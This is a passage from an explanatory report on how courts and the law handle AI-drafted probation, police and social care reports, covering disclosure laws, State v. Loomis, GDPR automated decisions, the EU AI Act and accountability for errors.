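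This is partly because software can log time spent, but judging accuracy takes skilled staff and access to the source. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) summarises discussions with suppliers, councils and other organisations in the sector. Contributors found time savings easier to demonstrate than effects on wellbeing or equity, and some worried that pressure to save money would rush tools into use. Councils wanted more consistent ways of measuring accuracy, and contributors thought monitoring should cover critical omissions, bias and respectful language as well as the transcript. The discussions were not a formal study, but they suggest that many councils already know about these gaps in measurement.

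Some published work has measured accuracy or bias, not just time. The Home Office had specialists check the accuracy of every summary in its asylum pilot. Rickman tested for bias and put the code online, so a council could repeat the test with its own records. The council would have to persuade its supplier either to disclose which model the tool uses or to run the test for it.

Councils could also share the work. If the 85 councils that use Magic Notes jointly audited 300 meeting notes, which would take the 600 hours estimated above, each would contribute about seven hours of staff time. The result would apply to the tool in general, but each council would still have to test its own prompts and templates, because an error caused by one council's heading won't appear in other councils' notes.

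## What do courts and the law require?

Suppose Mr A's officer had signed the model's draft without correcting it. The court would then read that Mr A drinks heavily and "has disengaged from supervision". To contest this, he needs to know that a model wrote it, see what the model produced, test whether it is accurate, and have a person take responsibility for it. No legal system seems to guarantee him all of this yet. The most specific rules concern police reports, and others come from disputes about credit scores or expert witnesses, so it is often unclear how they apply to probation and social care.

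### Finding out that a model was involved

Utah and California both passed laws in 2025 on police reports written with AI. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on any police report or other law enforcement record created wholly or partly with generative AI. The author must also certify that they have checked the record for accuracy, according to the Utah Legislature's summary of the bill.

California's SB 524, now *Penal Code section 13663*, requires a police report written with AI to name every AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." According to the California Legislature's analysis, the officer's signature verifies that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.

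A standard disclosure sentence also makes AI-drafted reports searchable. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which requires a similar disclosure, searched for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce such a list. They would therefore struggle to draw a random sample of AI-drafted reports for an audit.

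The Californian law applies to agencies that employ peace officers, and California counts probation officers as peace officers. The law may therefore cover a probation report on Mr A, although its definition of a vendor mentions only police reports. It probably doesn't cover most child protection social workers.

AI can also influence a report that doesn't carry the label. Suppose a model writes the notes of Mr A's supervision meetings, and his officer then writes the assessment from those notes without AI. The officer could reasonably think that AI did not generate any part of the report, and leave the label off. But if the model left the Sunday visit out of the notes, the assessment could omit it too.

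In England and Wales, the defence receives a copy of the pre-sentence report, but no statute appears to require the report to disclose that a model helped write it. The police have similar freedom. According to LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'*, London Assembly member Marina Ahmad found that no legislation specifically governs police use of AI, and that London's police force largely writes its own rules on AI and can change them.

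### Seeing what the model wrote

Mr A may know that AI helped write a report without knowing which sentences it wrote. In 2025, EFF examined public records and manuals for Draft One, the police report tool. It found that when an officer copied the finished text into the report and closed the window, the model's draft disappeared. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed an acknowledgement, but not what the model had written or what the officer had changed.

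Axon, the tool's maker, chose this design. A product manager said the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Another employee compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every draft they type. The comparison is weak because a typed draft has one author. EFF points out that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could blame the AI for the contradiction, and nobody could prove otherwise.

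California now requires agencies to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report. They must also record who created the report and which video or audio it relied on, according to the California State Senate. Draft One, as EFF described it, could not have complied, so Axon presumably had to change the tool for California customers. Utah's law has no such requirement.

The California Penal Code defines the first draft as the initial document that AI alone produced. If an officer rejects that draft, generates two more and edits the third, the law does not clearly require the agency to keep the third. Mahony reports in *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software* that public defenders in Connecticut proposed keeping every draft. Mr A could then see what the officer changed, but he would still need the recording to find what the model left out, and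 the prompt and model version to rerun the model.

Keeping drafts creates work, as Hertfordshire Constabulary found when it had to disclose every version of its AI-generated witness statements. Prosecutors in England and Wales must disclose material that might reasonably help the defence or weaken their own case, and an earlier version in which a witness says something different could easily meet that test. If 20 witnesses each have four versions, someone has to read 80 documents instead of 20. Axon wanted to spare its customers these "headaches", but the drafts would also let a defence lawyer discover that "no threats" had become "threats". Pre-sentence reports are not prosecution evidence, so this duty probably wouldn't give Mr A the drafts of his own assessment.

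Parties to American civil cases may be able to see AI prompts that a criminal defendant facing prison could not. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026), a law firm's article, explains that the other side can sometimes obtain an expert's prompts, uploads and AI responses. A draft report may stay confidential if the expert took a substantial part in creating it, but not necessarily if the expert just adopted an analysis supplied by AI.

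### Testing the text: *State v. Loomis*

The leading American decision on risk scores in sentencing is *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The presentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

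Loomis argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy because the company kept its formula secret. He also argued that using the scores denied him an individualized sentence because they relied on data about groups, and he objected that they took his sex into account.

The court rejected his appeal but limited how judges may use scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with COMPAS scores has to carry five warnings:

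- the company keeps its method secret;
- the scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

These conditions assume that a judge can set the score aside and base the decision on the rest of the report. This is much harder if a model also drafted the rest. Suppose the judge ignores Mr A's "medium" rating but imposes a strict sentence based on the report's statements that he drinks heavily, has threatened Ms B before and has disengaged from supervision. All three statements are errors from the model's draft, though they look like the independent reasons that *Loomis* requires.

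Prose is easier to contest than a score in one respect. The Wisconsin court thought it important that Loomis could check the facts behind his score, such as his answers and criminal record. Mr A can also dispute every sentence in his assessment. But he still can't tell what influenced the rating, and he has little reason to complain that the report leaves out his Sunday visit. Ms B would want that corrected, but she isn't a party to the sentencing and may never see the report. The right to contest an assessment therefore does little to correct errors that make someone look safer.

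Warnings for AI-written prose would also need different content. They could list for the judge which passages a model drafted, how often audits had found material errors in such drafts, and whom the agency had tested the system on. Few agencies could supply the error rate today. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome in *Loomis*, thought the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem, and a language model is considerably harder to understand.

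### Evidence rules and expert reports

Another way to protect people is to exclude unreliable AI output from court. In American federal courts, an expert witness must already show that their methods are reliable. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees a gap when the witness isn't an expert. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

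Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would fill this gap by applying the reliability standards for expert testimony to AI output presented without an expert. The advisory committee declined to advance the rule in May 2026 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The committee's redraft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. It would also require advance notice to the other side, so they would at least know that AI was involved.

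National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports critics' fears that the original version of the rule would cover ordinary location data and surveillance footage, and that the cost of technical experts would favour richer parties. At a meeting in October 2026, panellists still struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the output of ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Before that, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

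Adopting it would change little for most case decisions. Under *Rule 1101* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, those rules (apart from the ones on privilege) don't apply to sentencing, bail, or granting and revoking probation. State courts and parole boards have their own rules. The redraft also defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions". That definition covers a risk rating, but arguably not a meeting summary that omits a visit.

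Some courts regulate the use of AI in particular documents. Since February 2025, the Supreme Court of New South Wales has barred generative AI from producing the content of witness statements, affidavits and character references, because these should reflect the person's own knowledge. Experts need the court's permission to use generative AI to draft any part of a report.

England and Wales may take a milder approach. In 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, consulted on requiring a declaration that AI had not generated or reworded a trial witness statement. Experts would have to explain any use of AI beyond administrative tasks such as transcription. That exception could be too broad, since many "transcription" tools also summarise. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes an Ontario committee's proposal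 to make parties disclose which AI system was used, how its makers trained it and the prompts. Both sets of proposals are for civil cases, and it is unclear whether courts elsewhere would treat a routine probation report as expert evidence.

No published judgment appears to address whether a court may rely on an AI-drafted probation, social work or psychological report. The closest may be *DPP v Khan*, a 2024 sentencing decision from the Australian Capital Territory. The judge suspected from the wording that a language model had helped write a character reference from the offender's brother, and gave the reference little weight. Models now write more naturally, so a judge would be less likely to notice. In Victoria, the child protection department withdrew its ChatGPT-written report before the court had to rule on it.

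### When does a draft become the decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply, for example where national law authorises such decisions with suitable safeguards. The GDPR generally covers social care, while a separate EU directive with a similar rule covers the police and other criminal justice authorities.

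A 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, case C-634/21, weakens the argument that an agency's decisions are never solely automated because an official signs every assessment. A German woman had been refused a loan because of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The court wanted to avoid a gap in which the lender made the decision but only SCHUFA knew how the score worked.

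The same gap could arise if a model drafts an assessment, an officer signs it and a court follows it. The argument for applying the SCHUFA reasoning is stronger if the draft contains a risk rating, which resembles a credit score, than if it only summarises a meeting. It is also stronger for decisions an agency makes itself, such as one about a care package, than for a sentence passed by a judge who has heard from the defence. No ruling seems to have extended the reasoning to drafted prose.

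How often officials adopt the model's draft would be important evidence of whether the model is effectively making the decision, but it can mislead. Suppose officials sign the model's rating in 970 of 1,000 cases. They could be rubber-stamping it, or the model could usually be right. The agency could tell the difference if officials had recorded their own ratings first. Say they initially agreed with the model in 700 cases and kept those ratings. Then they initially disagreed in 300 cases and switched to the model's rating in 270 of them, or 90%. That 90% would be much better evidence than the 97% adoption rate that the model was effectively making the decision.

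British law has moved towards a similar test. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. An officer who skims a draft and signs it may not meet that standard, though courts have not yet decided how much involvement is enough.

If a decision counts as automated, the person affected can demand an explanation. In case C-203/22, decided in 2025, an Austrian woman was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to show it to a regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

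A model's own rationale would probably not satisfy this ruling, because it may not describe what produced the rating. But the court also suggested that it could be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A counterfactual test provides that explanation. An agency could tell Mr A, for example, that removing his earlier convictions lowered his rating from "medium" to "low" in most runs, while removing the Sunday visit hardly changed it.

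Mr A can also ask an agency to correct inaccurate personal data about him, whether or not the decision was automated. This right is useful against "a history of heavy drinking", which nothing in the record supports. It is much weaker against the "medium" rating, because the agency can answer that this is a professional opinion, accurately recorded.

### The EU AI Act and the argument over OxRec

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they affect a particular person. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing someone's risk of offending or reoffending for law enforcement, helping judges research and interpret facts and law, examining asylum claims, and deciding who is eligible for essential public services. The list does not name child protection, so a tool that drafts reports on removing children would count as high-risk only if it fit one of the listed uses.

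Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it and stay alert to automation bias. Public bodies that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them and tell those affected that a system is being used. A person can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision with serious effects, even if a human made the final choice. This would help Mr A in cases where Article 22 does not.

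A supplier may be exempt from most of these duties if its system only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to profiling, which is using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The supplier of a note-taking tool could therefore argue that its product only prepares for the officer's work, but the supplier of a model that rates Mr A's risk could not. This distinction has the same weakness as treating note-taking as clerical, since a bad summary can also change the assessment.

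The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use, which is presumably why the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid gives 2030 as the date for OxRec.

That date matters only if OxRec is an AI system. The inspectorate decided that it is, because OxRec's developers used data on Swedish prisoners whose outcomes were known to work out how each fact relates to reoffending. This resembles how engineers train machine learning models. The probation service disagreed. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch legal analysis, argues that both readings are defensible.

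The dispute is about whether OxRec can "infer" how to produce its output. In a Cox regression like OxRec, people choose the variables and how they combine, and the algorithm finds only the weights. A neural network can also learn from the data how variables combine, for example that young people with many convictions form a separate risk group. This difference could be a reason to class OxRec as ordinary statistics. However, Bijlsma and colleagues point out that computer scientists call some equally simple methods machine learning, such as one often used in spam filters. They also note that OxRec's purpose is prediction, which the Act lists as a typical output of AI.

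They are less convinced by how the inspectorate treated the three tools for sexual offences. It excluded them because people had devised their scoring rules, although the tools also rest on statistical research. Some risk tools can be filled in on paper, and a paper form is not a machine-based system under the Act, so the same formula might be regulated only when it is used on a computer.

A broad reading of the Act's definition of AI could cover much of the everyday statistics used in schools, banks and hospitals, while a narrow one would leave out formulas that can affect someone's liberty. Only the Court of Justice can settle this. A language model is clearly an AI system, so its supplier can't argue that it falls outside the definition and would have to show that its use isn't high-risk. This could give agencies an incentive to prefer an old formula because it might escape the rules,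 even if a newer system predicted better.

### Why police in England and Wales paused some uses

In June 2026, Alex Murray, who heads the national policing centre Police.AI, disclosed that he had told forces to stop using AI for some documents that go to court. Infobae's *Piden a la policía en Inglaterra y Gales que no use la IA para documentos judiciales* (2026) reports that his unit had found forces using commercially available tools to turn police documents into court files. The pause also matters to probation because assessments draw on police statements such as Ms B's.

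The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, in *Brytyjski wymiar sprawiedliwości zmaga się z nowym problemem. Chodzi o AI*, reports that Murray told "some" forces to stop converting interview records into statements. Some headlines made this pause sound like an order to every force. Murray had similar doubts about using AI for the lists of evidence that police must disclose to the defence. He knew of no prosecution that had already collapsed because of AI.

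Murray wanted accuracy "beyond reasonable doubt", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*. This standard doesn't specify an error rate for police forces to aim for, and nobody has shown that statements written by officers meet it. Murray also said every force would have a policy that staff must check everything produced by Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

Such checking had already failed at West Midlands Police. In a report used to justify banning Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a football match in November 2025, the force cited an earlier match against West Ham that never took place, an error generated by Copilot. Henrys reports in *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’* that a review found eight inaccuracies and that the force apologised. The chief constable retired after the home secretary said she had lost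 confidence in him.

A detective in Derbyshire is under criminal investigation over allegations of using AI to create evidence. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Thorne) reports that the detective allegedly told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions, and that several rape convictions are under review. Nobody has been charged. If the allegations are true, requiring the detective to review the text would not have helped, because the detective wanted it to mislead. The saved prompts would probably be the best evidence of what happened.

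Police.AI is developing its own tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots starting in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. Thorne suggests that defence lawyers may ask what information the AI received, what it produced, what anyone changed, and whether somebody checked every claim against the original evidence. If a force's records don't contain the answers, it will have to rely on the officer's memory.

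### Who answers for an error?

In practice, the person who signs an assessment is the easiest to hold responsible. Social Work England, the regulator, requires social workers to keep accurate records of how they reach decisions, and makes no exception for text written by software. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors that AI tools introduce, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. Its interviewees mostly accepted this; Browne Jacobson lists among the institute's findings that social workers assume full responsibility for the tools.

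The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, takes a similar view. In October 2026, it was investigating two cases of alleged gross misconduct involving AI. Its director general, Rachel Watson, warned that officers who believed they were doing the right thing could face misconduct investigations because they did not know what their force allowed. Luck reports in *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately* that Watson held forces responsible for having clear policies and communicating them regularly.

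Making the signer responsible gives Mr A's lawyer someone to question and officers a reason to check the assessment. But the signer often controls very little. One manager told the Ada Lovelace researchers that they wanted to test whether AI could let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. If a social worker then misses an error because they had no time to check, the manager's choice is part of the reason. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues add that practitioners may have to defend outputs they cannot explain, and that it can be unclear whether the practitioner, the organisation or the developer should be responsible for a harmful decision.

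It seems fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party could have prevented. An officer who leaves in a claim that the record plainly contradicts should answer for it. An agency should answer for a workload that leaves no time for checking, or a template that turns "not asked" into "no". A supplier should answer for an update that makes omissions more common. Regulators can already act against organisations. In Victoria, the privacy commissioner's office served its compliance notice on the department, not on the worker who had used ChatGPT. But it is easier to prove that an officer signed a false statement than that a workload caused it, so individuals will probably still bear most of the blame.

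### Ban it, label it or allow it?

Some authorities have banned AI-written police reports. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse any police narrative produced with AI's help, though they hope the tools will become reliable enough. Connecticut's chief state's attorney imposed a moratorium on AI-written criminal reports so that police could test the software and write rules. The main argument for a ban is that review misses many errors, and a false statement can spread into other documents before anyone notices. A ban also keeps officers in practice. Ahmad's report warned that new officers may never learn to spot a tool's mistakes if AI does the work that would have taught them how.

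However, bans are hard to enforce. The worker in Victoria used a public chatbot, and the department could not see what staff typed into it. Someone who breaks a ban has good reason to delete the draft. Mr A is then worse off than if the agency had allowed the tool and kept records. The Ontario subcommittee rejected restriction partly because it thought the technology was already too widespread for that to be viable.

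Requiring both disclosure and review, as California does, avoids this problem and gives the defence something to examine. But both can become routine. If every report carries the same label, judges will probably stop noticing it, and a signature doesn't prove that the signer reviewed the report carefully. Keeping the draft and the recording is more useful, because a lawyer can then check whether the review had any effect.

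Others would allow routine use under existing law. The Toronto Lawyers' Association argued that Ontario's current rules can already deal with AI-generated evidence. It is also arguably unfair to attach a warning only to AI-written notes, since an overworked officer's notes carry none and may be worse. James Arrowsmith of Browne Jacobson points out that an exhausted social worker typing up notes in the evening is hardly in a position to reflect on the case. But existing law mostly relies on someone objecting, and Mr A can't object to a model's involvement if he doesn't know about it.

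The right rule may depend on the document. A ban is easiest to defend for a statement like Ms B's, because the court needs her own account, and an officer who checks the text can't know what she would have said without the model. A ban is harder to defend for a note of a recorded meeting if the agency discloses that a model wrote the note and keeps the recording, because Mr A's lawyer can then listen to what he said.
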